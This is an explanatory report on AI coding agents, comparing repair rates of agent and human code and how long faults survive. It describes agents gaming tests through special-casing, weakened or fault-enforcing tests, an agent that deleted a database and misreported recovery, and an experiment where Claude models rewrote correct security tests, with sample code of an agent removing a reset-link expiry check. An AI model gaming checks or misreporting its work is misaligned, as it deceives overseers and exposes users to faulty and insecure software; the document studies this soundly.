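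The agent's confession is also weak evidence, for the same reason as Jesse's conversation with his agent. The agent was wrong about at least one thing. According to SFist (2025), it claimed that the data could not be recovered, but *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes Fast Company, says that Replit did recover it. Lemkin lost time but kept using Replit, which he said had made "mega improvements".

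### Which problems get written up

One good account is enough to show that agents sometimes change tests to make them easier to pass, or that a system caught cheating can cheat again in a way its developers miss. The accounts are much less useful for estimating how often either happens. Ng doesn't say how many changes his teams' agents made, so we can't calculate a rate from his examples. Meiklejohn gives totals, but only for one unusual project in which agents wrote nearly everything. People are also more likely to write about a deleted database than about a month in which the agent behaved well, so these accounts make agents look worse than they are.

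A bias in the other direction affects masked bugs especially, because developers can't report bugs they haven't found, and they find the obvious ones first. Suppose agents leave 100 gamed changes in the code of shops like the one in the example. Twenty are special-cased functions that ship almost everything free, and the shops find 18 of these within a week. The other 80 are weakened tests that hide a small undercharge, and the shops find eight in the first year.

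If the developers wrote up every case they found, they would produce 26 reports, while the other 74 of the 100 changes were still in the code. Although 80 percent of the gaming was subtle, about 70 percent of the reports would describe special-casing that somebody noticed within a week. A reader might reasonably but wrongly conclude that gaming is mostly crude and quickly caught.

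## Do merged agent changes need more repair than human ones?

A project's history is better evidence than developers' stories of how often merged changes turn out to be faulty, because every repair leaves a record whether or not anyone writes about it. In 2026, three research groups used such records to compare agents' changes with people's. One found that agent changes needed somewhat more repair, and the other two found no clear difference. All three studied AI-written code in general and did not look for gamed tests.

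### Linking a fix to the change it repairs

Developers seldom record which earlier change a fix repairs, so researchers have to infer it. *Who Finishes the Job?* did this for 6,774 merged agent PRs and 5,044 merged human PRs from GitHub repositories with at least 500 stars. The agent PRs date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they come from agents several generations older than today's.

A later pull request was a candidate fix if it met four conditions:

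- It merged in the same repository within 30 days of the earlier one.
- The dataset labelled it as a fix.
- It changed at least one of the same files.
- At least one of the shared files was not boilerplate, such as a changelog, which almost every pull request touches.

Many candidates meet these conditions by coincidence. If an agent changes `shipping_cost` on Monday and someone repairs a different function in the same file on Thursday, Thursday's change is a candidate. Two of the researchers therefore read 50 pairs, judged whether the later pull request fixed the specific change made by the earlier one, and agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the other 4,716 pairs from their titles, descriptions, commit messages and diffs. A researcher checked a sample and confirmed 54 of the 60 pairs that the model had called fixes.

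The data covered the full 30 days after merging for 4,505 of the agent merges. Of these, 22.9 percent had a candidate fix but only 4.5 percent had a verified one, or about 4.1 percent after allowing for the model's errors. Half of the merges that needed a fix within the month got it in the first week.

### Agent merges against human merges

To compare agents with people, the researchers used only the period that both sets of pull requests cover:

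| Who wrote the merged change | Merges | With a candidate fix | With a verified fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 20.9% | 3.68% |
| Humans | 4,063 | 14.7% | 2.34% |

The difference is about 1.3 verified fixes per 100 merges, but it could come from the projects instead of the agents. Suppose 10 percent of merges need a fix in one project and 2 percent in another, and these rates are the same for agents and humans. The first project has 200 agent merges and 50 human ones, and the second has 50 agent merges and 200 human ones. Across both projects, 8.4 percent of agent merges would need a fix, compared with 3.6 percent of human ones.

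The Mantel–Haenszel method avoids this problem by comparing agents and people within each repository and then combining the results. For each repository, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of agent merges with and without a fix, *c* and *d* the same for human merges, and *n* the total. The combined odds ratio is

OR = Σ(*ad*/*n*) ÷ Σ(*bc*/*n*)

The corrected ratio is exactly 1 in the invented example. In the real data, from 218 repositories with both kinds of merge, it was 1.62 (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.39). The uncorrected ratio is almost the same, so the mix of projects doesn't explain the difference. But the interval is wide, and the true ratio could be anywhere from slightly above 1 to more than 2.

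The ratio may also be too high for a reason this method can't correct. The study looked for fixes only among the agent and human PRs it had collected, and its human set is probably far from complete. It contains fewer merged human PRs than agent ones, which would be very unusual if the set were complete. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) collected the closed pull requests of 489 popular Python projects that use agents, and agents had written only 9,428 of the 220,612. If many human PRs are missing, so are many of the fixes that people wrote. People write most of the fixes to human code, so the missing fixes would lower the human rate more than the agent rate.

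Another error works in the opposite direction. Some "human" pull requests will contain unmarked agent code, which makes the two groups look more alike. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, show how easily this can happen. They combined two detection methods and found 850,157 commits (saved sets of changes) by Claude Code, but only 3.3 percent of these came from the agent's own account. A count based on pull requests misses 79 percent of the projects in which commits reveal Claude Code. Only 63 of the 4,505 agent merges in *Who Finishes the Job?* are Claude Code's, while Codex and Devin account for nearly four fifths.

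### Who writes the fixes

The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6 percent of the verified fixes to agent merges. People opened 27.4 percent, and other agents or bots opened the remaining 3 percent. People opened 38 percent of the fixes to Codex's merges and 5 percent of the fixes to Copilot's. They opened 89 percent of the fixes to human merges.

Agents wrote every commit in 76 percent of the fixes they opened, compared with 54 percent of their merged pull requests overall. These figures exclude Codex because it doesn't sign its commits.

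These figures don't show who noticed the fault. A customer may have complained to a developer, who then asked the agent to fix it. The human share is also probably too low if the data is missing many human PRs.

"The same agent" means the same product, so the session that writes the fix may have no information about the session that wrote the original code. The researchers point out that people who maintain their own code build up experience their colleagues can draw on later, and that an agent leaves no one with that experience. At the shop, a new session without the price list could easily treat the missing surcharge as deliberate.

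A high commit count is a warning sign that reviewers can see before merging. Within the same repository, and allowing for the number of files changed, a merged pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Anthropic similarly observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resorted to special-casing after repeated failures, and both findings suggest trouble with difficult tasks. But a pull request can also have many commits because a reviewer asked for improvements, and the study didn't check the code for special-casing.

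### New problems in merged bug fixes

If agents write most of the repairs to their own code, the quality of those repairs matters. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. The researchers ran SonarQube, a static analysis tool, on the code before and after each merge and recorded the new problems.

| Agent | Merged bug fixes | Share with a new problem |
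|---|---|---|
| Codex | 949 | 13.2% |
| Copilot | 106 | 20.8% |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% |

Overall, 190 of the fixes, or nearly 16 percent, introduced at least one new problem. The differences between agents mostly reflect the size of their changes. When Cynthia and colleagues counted problems per thousand changed lines, they found no statistically significant difference between agents, although Cursor's typical rate was still higher.

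Most of the 1,190 new problems were code smells, such as repeated text and needlessly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain but don't make it wrong. SonarQube classed only 48 as bugs, but rated 41 of those at its highest severity. The most common was a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which normally crashes a Python program when that line runs. Nobody checked whether any of these bugs caused a failure in use.

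The study has no human bug fixes for comparison, so it can't show whether agents do worse than people. SonarQube can find a problem before any user does, but it checks only for general patterns. It would not flag `return 4 + 2 * kg`, because none of its rules cover the shop's extra charge for heavy parcels.

### Fixes inside one company

Companies may handle agent code differently from open-source projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-created.

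If reviewers had let more faulty AI code through, the developers who submitted it should have had to fix it more often. For each pull request merged after the announcement, He and colleagues checked whether the same developer opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. They compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, and adjusted for size.

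| What the developer opened within 7 days | Base rate | Difference after an AI-labelled pull request |
|---|---|---|
| A bug fix | 45.5% | 5.3 points more often |
| A new feature | 58.0% | 4.8 points more often |

Busyness could explain the first row, which on its own suggests that AI code needs more repair. Developers may use AI most when they are busiest, and busy developers open more pull requests of every kind. To test this explanation, He and colleagues used new features as a placebo. Faulty code gives a developer another bug to fix but no reason to build another feature, so the rise in features shows how much of the rise in fixes is due to being busy.

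Other factors seem to explain nearly all of the gap. He and colleagues put the remaining difference at 0.3 percentage points (simple subtraction gives 0.5). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 78 percent of the time (p = 0.78). At 14 days the difference was 0.6 points, also well within the range of chance.

He and colleagues call this result suggestive because they didn't know which files each pull request had changed. If a developer merged a change to shipping prices and then repaired the login page, the repair counted as a follow-up fix. That is why the base rate is 45.5 percent within a week, while *Who Finishes the Job?* verified fixes for less than 5 percent of agent merges within a month. The company study also missed every fix by the developer's colleagues.

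The placebo may also remove some real repair work. If an agent delivers half a feature, the developer's next pull request may add the other half, which the study would count as a new feature.

Other figures from the company are mixed. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before but 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The company's data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired faulty AI code or dealt with old bugs that developers finally had time for. Pull requests that undo an earlier change grew by less than the total, to 1.4 times their former number. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower damage, especially since people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes.

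### Tracing bugs back to their source

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with the same number of merged human PRs from the same Python projects and periods. They looked for bug fixes by searching for commits with words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix" in their messages. They then traced the fixes back to earlier commits using SZZ, a method that attributes a bug to the commit that last changed the lines the fix altered.

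The researchers divided each project's use of agents into four equal periods. In every period, a smaller share of agent PRs than of human PRs introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period (p = 0.021), and even then it was negligible. With four tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance that at least one will look significant when there is no real difference is almost one in five. It is safer to say that the study detected no difference than that agents did better.

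SZZ also makes many mistakes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the version they used found 67 percent of the commits that had introduced bugs, but only 39 percent of the commits it flagged had introduced one. Such errors can hide a real difference. Suppose 8 percent of agent changes and 5 percent of human changes introduce a bug, and SZZ flags 67 percent of those changes and 7 percent of the harmless ones. It would then flag 11.8 percent of agent changes and 10.0 percent of human changes, so a bug rate that is 60 percent higher for agents would look only 18 percent higher.

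The agents may also have had easier work. Their most common tasks in these projects were documentation, updates to third-party libraries, and tests. Documentation changes are unlikely to break the product. The researchers matched pull requests by project and period but not by task, and *Who Finishes the Job?* didn't match them by task either.

The share of agent PRs that introduced a bug fell significantly between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents improved or that developers learned to check their work. But the data end in November 2025, so developers had less time to find bugs in the later changes.

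### Can all three results be right?

The company's result is consistent with the open-source one. A difference of 0.3 points with a p-value of 0.78 implies a margin of error of about two points either way, which is larger than the open-source gap of 1.3 points. The company study would also have had trouble detecting a gap that size because nearly half of its pull requests had a "fix" within a week anyway. If AI code had caused 1.3 extra repairs per 100 merges, only about 0.7 of them would have been to pull requests that had no other fix, and only those would have raised the measured rate.

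Changes in how developers work can also affect the measures differently. When an agent can write a fix in minutes, a team may repair small flaws it would once have left alone. *Who Finishes the Job?* would count each of these repairs against the agent that wrote the original code, even if people's code had just as many flaws. In the company, faster fixes might lead to more follow-ups after both AI-labelled and other pull requests without changing the difference between them.

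Newer models could be part of the explanation. The open-source comparison ends in June 2025, while the company's developers had access to Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026. But the company's data don't show which model wrote each change, and the company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with many new repositories and no limit on spending. A study would need to use the same measure on old and new models to show whether agents have improved.

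Of the three studies, *Who Finishes the Job?* gives the strongest evidence about the agents of early 2025, because it alone checked whether each fix repaired the change in question. Its result probably means that agent merges in popular open-source projects needed slightly more repair than human ones, perhaps one extra fix per 100 merges, but even that is uncertain because the human data are incomplete. None of the studies supports the claim that agent code needs several times as much repair, though they measured only the repairs developers actually made.

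### Faults that nobody fixes

Counts of follow-up fixes, like developers' own reports, miss faults that nobody has noticed, and gamed tests make faults harder to notice. *Who Finishes the Job?* would count the agent's merge as needing no repair unless someone at the shop found the missing surcharge within 30 days.

Masked bugs could even make agents look better than people. Suppose agents and people each merge 1,000 changes. Developers fix half of the ordinary faults within 30 days, but only one in ten of those that a gamed test hides:

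| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | 50 | 60 |
| Masked bugs | 30 | 0 |
| All faults | 80 | 60 |
| Faults fixed within 30 days | 28 | 30 |

In this invented example, the agents introduced a third more faults, yet their merges needed slightly fewer fixes. A longer observation period would help only if the masked bugs were found within it, and some faults stay in the code for many months.

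A bug may not be counted against the agent's merge even after someone finds and fixes it. Suppose the shop's accountant finds the undercharge after three weeks, and a developer adds the $15 in the invoicing program instead of in `shipping_cost`. The fix changes a different file, so *Who Finishes the Job?* wouldn't link it to the agent's merge. SZZ would trace the changed lines to whoever last edited the invoicing program, who may have done nothing wrong.

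A low rate of follow-up fixes can mean either good code or poor detection. Thorough tests and attentive users expose more faults, so a project that has them may record more fixes than a careless project with the same number of bugs. To count masked bugs, researchers would have to test a sample of merged changes against what the software was supposed to do, rather than wait for complaints, and none of these studies did that.

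## How long do the faults stay in the code?

A follow-up fix gives two dates for a fault, the merge that introduced it and the merge that repaired it. The time between them includes detection time and diagnosis time. Detection time runs from the first merge to the first failure that somebody notices, such as a crash, a complaint or a failed build. Diagnosis time runs from that failure to the discovery of its cause, after which the repair may take only minutes.

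### Detection and diagnosis

Test gaming can delay the detection of a fault because it removes the earliest warning. The original `test_heavy` would have exposed the missing surcharge before the merge. After the agent changes 69 to 54 in the test, the shop won't find the fault until someone notices a wrong price.

The length of that wait depends on how often the code gives a wrong answer and how likely somebody is to notice each one. Suppose the shop sends ten heavy parcels a week, and each undercharge has a 1 in 500 chance of being noticed. The average wait is 500 heavy parcels, or 50 weeks, and the chance of discovery in the first 30 days is about 8 percent. The special-cased function makes delivery free for almost every parcel. If the shop sends 200 parcels a week and someone questions one free delivery in ten, the average wait is less than a day.

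Diagnosis can take longer too, because the programmer looks elsewhere when `test_heavy` passes. A long detection time also leaves her with more changes to check. If the shop merges 20 changes a week, there are about 1,000 after 50 weeks. Once she has a correct test, she can find the faulty change in about ten runs by testing a version from the middle of the period, discarding half the changes, and repeating. Most of the time goes by before she doubts the existing test and looks up the price list.

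This is an inference, because nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to diagnose faults in AI-written code. A project's history rarely records when somebody first saw a failure, and some faults never cause a failure because a reviewer or an automatic check finds them first.

### Tracing issues to the latest version

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) provides the most evidence on how long problems in AI-written code last. It covers 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Each commit carried an explicit sign of GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, such as a bot account or a co-author line.

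For every commit, they ran static analysis on the changed Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, before and after the commit. They counted an issue as introduced only if it was new and was on a line the commit changed. They found 484,366 such issues, which came from 9.1 percent of the commits. Of these issues, 89.3 percent were code smells, 6.0 percent were correctness issues (mostly names that the code uses but never defines), and the rest were security issues.

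The researchers then looked for each issue in the latest version of its repository. They followed renamed files and matched the type of issue and the surrounding code, since line numbers shift as a file changes. Survival data were available for 464,900 issues:

| Time since the commit | Issues | Still present | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
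| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 105,364 | 22.7% |

The survival rate depends surprisingly little on age. Of the issues that are three to six months old, 28.2 percent are still in the code. If developers had kept removing issues at the pace that cleared 79 percent of the youngest group, only about 1 percent would remain after 18 weeks, assuming the average issue in that group is six weeks old. Developers seem to remove most issues early and seldom touch the rest. This fits the finding in *Who Finishes the Job?* that half of the merges needing a fix within a month got it in the first week. But the four age groups contain different issues from different periods, so the table doesn't follow one set of issues as it ages.

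Some of the early removal may also have happened before any merge. Liu and colleagues measured survival from the commit and searched every branch. An issue would count as removed if an agent introduced it in one commit and fixed it in the next, before the work was merged, or if it was on a branch that the project abandoned. The survival rate for issues that reached the main branch could therefore be higher than 22.7 percent.

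An issue can also disappear because someone deleted or rewrote the whole file. The study counts such an issue as resolved, though nobody may ever have noticed it. This makes no difference to a team that only wants the fault out of its product, but it matters a lot when estimating how long faults take to detect.

Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. They could verify 99 of 100 commits, and all 99 showed traces of an AI tool. They also examined 99 issues reported by the static analysis tools, of which 85.9 percent were real and the rest were false alarms. The method for determining whether an issue had survived was correct in 84.8 percent of cases. Of the issues it reported as surviving, 86.7 percent had survived, and it found 81.2 percent of all those that had.

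These percentages imply that the method classed 45 of the 99 sampled issues as surviving, twice the 22.7 percent rate in the full data. The sample was evidently atypical, so its error rates can't be used to correct the full-data rate. It may be atypical because issues come in large batches. The 28,931 correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, an average of more than 17 each, and deleting one file can remove a whole batch.

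Liu and colleagues chose not to compare AI-written code with human-written code because unmarked AI code would contaminate any set of supposedly human commits. Their figures therefore don't show whether issues last longer in AI-written code than in other code.

### Five faults and what exposed them

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* includes several cases with dates. The titles of the commits that fixed them give some idea of how each fault came to light:

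| Project | What the AI tool did | Time in the code | What probably exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchiveBox | Wrote code that silently ignores any error when it loads a data file | Hours | Comments from an AI code reviewer |
| Stirling-PDF | Left a variable that nothing uses | One day | A linter, which checks code against a list of rules |
| librealsense | Replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant | Over three weeks | A weekly CI run |
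| firecrawl | Passed on a value called `cache` that doesn't exist in that function | 42 days | An error on import |
| crewAI tools | Made a web request with no time limit | Over a year, and still present | Nothing yet |

In the two quickest cases, an automated tool flagged the fault by reading the code, without anyone having to run it. The librealsense fault crashed a test script, but only when someone ran it. The title of the fix mentions a weekly CI run, so the fault may have remained until a scheduled run reached it or someone had time to look at the result.

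The firecrawl fault was just as easy to notice, since any call to the function would have stopped with an error, yet it lasted six weeks. Either few people used the function or those who did took a while to report the error. The title of the fix describes a related error when a program loaded the library, so the developer may have found the undefined value while repairing something else. Devin had introduced the undefined value in a commit that was also meant as a repair.

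The web request in the crewAI tools works normally while the remote service answers. If the service stops responding, the program may wait forever, and a user would probably blame the service. Devin added the request in December 2024, in a commit whose title mentions only final formatting changes.

The researchers picked these examples, so their order proves little, but it does make sense. The faults disappeared quickly when a machine could recognise them from the text of the code, more slowly when someone had to run the code to find them, and not at all when they appeared only under a rare condition.

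None of the five involves test gaming, and this method would have had great difficulty finding one that did. Liu and colleagues excluded test files from their analysis, so a weakened test would not appear in their data. Special-casing happens in production code, which they did analyse, but static analysis doesn't recognise it. At most, a linter might flag the unexplained numbers in `if kg == 25: return 69`.

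The most common issue in the study, with 41,374 cases, was broad exception handling, which means catching every kind of error instead of the expected one. The ArchiveBox code is an extreme example, because it catches the error and then does nothing. Code like this can make other faults take longer to find, because the failure that would have revealed them never reaches the user or the log.

### How long agent code goes unchanged

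In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) avoided the need to recognise faults by following every line until somebody changed it or 2025 ended. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. The pull requests come from the AIDev dataset and date from before August 2025, so each line had at least five months to change.

By then, counting every pull request equally, developers or agents had modified 28.0 percent of the agent lines and 34.5 percent of the human ones. The lines that changed did so after a median of about 40 days. Within the same repositories, agent lines that were still unchanged were then modified at 0.83 times the rate of human ones (hazard ratio, 95 percent interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agent lines lasted somewhat longer. The difference appeared only after the first two weeks.

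If every line counts equally instead, the ratio is 0.91 with an interval of 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference could be due to chance. A few enormous pull requests largely determine that result. *Will It Survive?* gives an invented example in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, while 99 others add ten lines each that never change. In that project, 91 percent of the lines have changed, but they come from only 1 percent of the pull requests.

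The same researchers examined such choices more thoroughly in a second paper (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*). A single pull request by Devin to the project pdfme supplied 42 percent of Devin's lines, and hardly any of them changed. Devin's code appeared to last slightly longer than human code across all repositories (a ratio of 0.90), but appeared to change about 40 percent faster than human code when that pull request was excluded. Neither result was statistically significant. For the other agents, mostly Copilot, nearly all the analyses suggested that their code lasts longer than human code. Neither paper supports the fear that agents write throwaway code that teams soon have to replace.

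Long-lived lines may still be wrong. *Will It Survive?* acknowledges that code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects. The shop's line `return 4 + 2 * kg` would count as surviving for as long as the shop undercharged. The fault there is a missing surcharge, which can't be followed by tracking lines because nobody wrote a line for it.

### Whether the later changes are repairs

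If defects in agent code surface late, bug fixes should make up a larger share of later changes to agent code than to human code. *Will It Survive?* sorted the changes by keywords in their descriptions and found that 35.6 percent of those to agent code were bug fixes, compared with 32.5 percent for human code. The difference is too small to mean much. In the second paper, Rahman and colleagues had three language models sort the changes, then used human labels to adjust the results for the models' errors. They found that bug fixes made up about 24 percent of the changes to both agent and human code.

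In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They also found no clear overall difference in how soon lines written by agents and lines written by humans changed. But bug fixes changed agent lines at a rate 49 percent higher than human lines, with an interval from 5 to 112 percent. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agent lines and 2.7 percent of human lines.

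The two groups disagree partly about how to recognise a bug fix. Xia and Miller used rules based on file types and keywords, and a language model when the rules gave no clear answer. One of them labelled 100 commits by hand, and the labels agreed almost perfectly with their method (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Rahman and colleagues got only 0.38 for their own keyword rules on 618 commits. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result changed with the method used to recognise fixes. The projects and periods also differ, so it remains unclear who is right about the bug fixes.

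In Xia and Miller's data, both agent and human code collected bug fixes fastest in the first few weeks after the merge. The curve for agent code rose above the one for human code early, and the two then ran roughly parallel. So if agent code does have extra faults, developers seem to find most of the ones they ever find soon after the merge. This counts against the idea that faults in agent code are generally slow to surface.

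Khosravani and Mockus found evidence that agents cause fewer faults than expected. When a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to the same file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. This measure could miss a fault that stays in the code for a long time, because other people may edit the file before anyone fixes it. That probably doesn't distort the overall result much. In a sample of 357 cases, checking who wrote the repaired lines gave the same result as this measure, AI or human, 99 percent of the time.

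These comparisons, like counts of follow-up fixes, miss faults that nobody has fixed. So does *PROBE* (2026), which modelled when maintainers fixed 2,445 known bugs in 17 projects. It measured time in bug-fixing commits instead of days, because a month without fixes may mean either that few bugs are left or that the maintainers were on holiday.

### Why gamed code is probably slow to surface

No study has measured how long gamed code lasts. Judging from these results, faults that a gamed test hides probably stay in the code for a long time, at least when the wrong answers look believable.

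The main reason is that the faults found quickly were found because some check flagged them. A gamed change has already passed the check most likely to flag it, because the agent kept working until it did. Linters don't flag it either. The fault is then found only if a person sees a wrong result and recognises it as wrong, which is unlikely with a price as believable as $64.

A weakened test is also likely to stay unchanged. *Will It Survive?* found that lines in test files changed at a 27 percent lower rate than other lines, after adjusting for each file's history. In the simulation by Charoosaei and colleagues, fault-enforcing tests almost never began to detect their faults as the projects developed. Neither result involves deliberate gaming, but a test that expects $54 would stay in the suite for the same reasons.

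The general studies can't rule this out, because gamed changes are probably too rare to affect their averages much. If 1 percent of agents' changes were gamed and nobody ever edited them again, the share of agent-written lines that were later modified would fall by less than a third of a percentage point.

There are also good reasons to think some faults won't stay long. Gamed tests often exist because somebody cared about the behaviour. If a customer reported that heavy parcels were too cheap and the agent faked the repair, the customer or the accountant may check the next invoice and complain again within days. Agents also seem to game tests mainly in difficult code. If developers return to that code often, they may rewrite the gamed part before anyone notices it. *Will It Survive?* found that files with many recent changes tend to change again soon. Crude special-casing can also fail on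 the first real input, as it does in the shop.

The inference is therefore strongest for a weakened test of behaviour that users seldom see or can't easily judge, and weak for a fake fix to a bug that someone has reported and is waiting on.

### What would prove this wrong

Researchers could study this directly by starting with changes merged a year or two ago. They would run the old tests on the new code, change the inputs to look for special-casing, and check any suspicious result against the requirements at the time. This would identify changes in which gaming hid a real fault. The 458 tests that lost all their checks in the pull requests Milanese and colleagues studied would be a reasonable place to begin.

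The researchers would also need ordinary faults of similar severity from the same projects, ones that tests had missed even though nobody had gamed them. They would have to look for both kinds in the code as it was when merged, because later bug fixes would reveal only faults that somebody has already found.

Researchers could use a project's history to measure how long each fault lasted, with a Kaplan–Meier estimate to account for faults that are still there. If faults in code that games its tests disappeared at least as quickly as ordinary ones, the inference that they last longer would be wrong. Researchers would need to count separately any faults that disappeared because code was rewritten or a file was deleted, since nobody may have detected them.

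Bug reports could help separate the time taken to detect a fault from the time taken to diagnose it. The first complaint shows when the fault was detected, and the discussion below it often shows when a developer found the cause. If faults in code that games its tests took longer to be reported than other faults, but no longer to diagnose afterwards, then the passing test would have delayed detection without misleading the programmer who investigated.

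## Does gaming tests open security holes?

Gaming a test can open a security hole, and in one experiment agents often rewrote correct security tests to accept broken code. The evidence does not include a real break-in.

Unlike most requirements, a security requirement usually specifies what a program must not do, such as show your orders to a stranger. Customers don't try to break in, so ordinary use never shows whether such a rule still holds. If an agent removes the rule and its test, every feature keeps working, whereas the missing surcharge produced a wrong price that somebody might question.

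There are also fewer tests for security than for functionality. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes SusVibes, a benchmark built from code in which human developers had left vulnerabilities. Its tasks average 66.9 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests, so weakening a single security test could remove much of the protection.

### An expired password-reset link

Suppose the shop emails a link to customers who forget their password. The link should stop working after an hour, because old emails can end up in backups or on other people's computers.

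```python
def reset_password(link, new_password, now):
    if now - link.created > timedelta(hours=1):
        return "expired"
    link.customer.set_password(new_password)
    return "ok"

def test_expired_link():
    link = make_link(created=NOON)
    result = reset_password(link, "new-password", NOON + timedelta(hours=2))
    assert result == "expired"
```

A developer then writes a test of the whole reset process, using a sample email saved last month, and asks an agent to make it pass. It fails because the link in the email is a month old. The right repair is to put a fresh link in the new test. The agent deletes the expiry check instead, which makes `test_expired_link` fail, so it changes that test too:

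```python
def reset_password(link, new_password, now):
    link.customer.set_password(new_password)
    return "ok"

def test_expired_link():
    link = make_link(created=NOON)
    result = reset_password(link, "new-password", NOON + timedelta(hours=2))
    assert result == "ok"   # previously "expired"
```

The build passes, and customers can still use a new link to choose a new password. The only difference customers see is that old links work too, and the people who click them are glad they do.

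| Who might notice | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer | Before the merge | Sees "expired" change to "ok" and asks why |
| A developer | The next time someone works on password resets | Sees that the function has no time limit |
| A security tester | At the next audit, if the shop has one | Tries an old link |
| A customer | After an attack | Can't log in, because someone else has changed the password |

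The reviewer has the best chance of catching the flaw, since the test's name now contradicts its assertion. Static analysis is no more likely to catch it than to catch the missing surcharge, and thousands of customers can reset their passwords without anyone noticing a problem. After an attack, the server's log would show an ordinary password reset, and the investigator would find a passing test called `test_expired_link`, whose name suggests that expired links are rejected.

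An attacker would still need a copy of an old link. If the shop also cancels each link after its first use, only unused links are dangerous. Andrew Ng's account of an agent that loosened password resets shows that this kind of shortcut can reach production, although he doesn't mention a test.

### Agents that rewrite security tests

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that keep notes from one session to the next would make this kind of edit. Five Claude models first did a series of ordinary repairs, ten in the main experiment, where the code was correct and its test was out of date, so updating the test was the right fix. The agents often noted a general rule to update the test when it disagrees with the code.

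The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the code was broken. The agent couldn't edit the code, so it should have left the test failing and reported the problem. In 27 of the cases, the fault weakened access control, login sessions, cryptography or network rules.

When they had their notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 changed the test in 77 to 80 percent of attempts at these 27 cases so that it no longer detected the fault. Without notes, they did so in at most 15 percent. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to any role it didn't recognise. The five models hid this fault in 33 of 60 attempts with notes and in none of 15 without. Thirty of the 33 rewritten tests were fault-enforcing, because they required that an unknown role be allowed to delete things.

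Across all 50 cases, 79 percent of the rewritten tests made the same call as before but expected the faulty result. Another 20 percent used a different input that didn't trigger the fault. In the shop, such a test would try the reset link after 30 minutes instead of two hours. With notes from ten repairs, the Claude models never hid a fault by deleting a test or an assertion. A search for tests that had lost all their checks, like the one by Milanese and colleagues, would therefore have missed all of these edits.

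The notes usually did more harm than the transcripts of the sessions they came from. Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82 percent of attempts with its own notes, but in less than 1 percent with the full transcripts instead. The transcripts showed why each test had needed an update, which a short rule can leave out. But the transcripts also raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of hiding the fault from 11 to 45 percent.

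These rates don't show how often agents weaken security tests in real work. The agents had no honest way to pass, as in *ImpossibleBench*, and nobody reviewed their changes. In the main experiment, every earlier session had also called for the same repair, though a single such session was enough to push Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 above 50 percent. The experiment does show that agents will rewrite a correct security test without an attacker or a dishonest instruction.

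### Working code that fails security tests

An agent can also leave a security hole without changing a test. Several benchmarks measure how often this happens by running both functional and security tests on the same code.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each one, they removed the vulnerable code and asked an agent to write it again. They varied how much code they removed, using three sizes from a single function to a large part of the project, which gave 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security.

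The agents did not see the functional tests, which checked the features, or the security tests, which attacked the running program. To validate the tests, the researchers confirmed that the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and that the repaired code passed both.

| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests | Passed both | Passed both with a security reminder |
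|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.3% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 25.8% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 19.3% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 18.2% | 16.4% | not tested |

The "both" column matters most, because a program that does nothing can pass a security test. Fable 5 wrote working code in 410 tasks, but 297 of those programs (72 percent) were open to the attack, and a team using only functional tests would have accepted them all.

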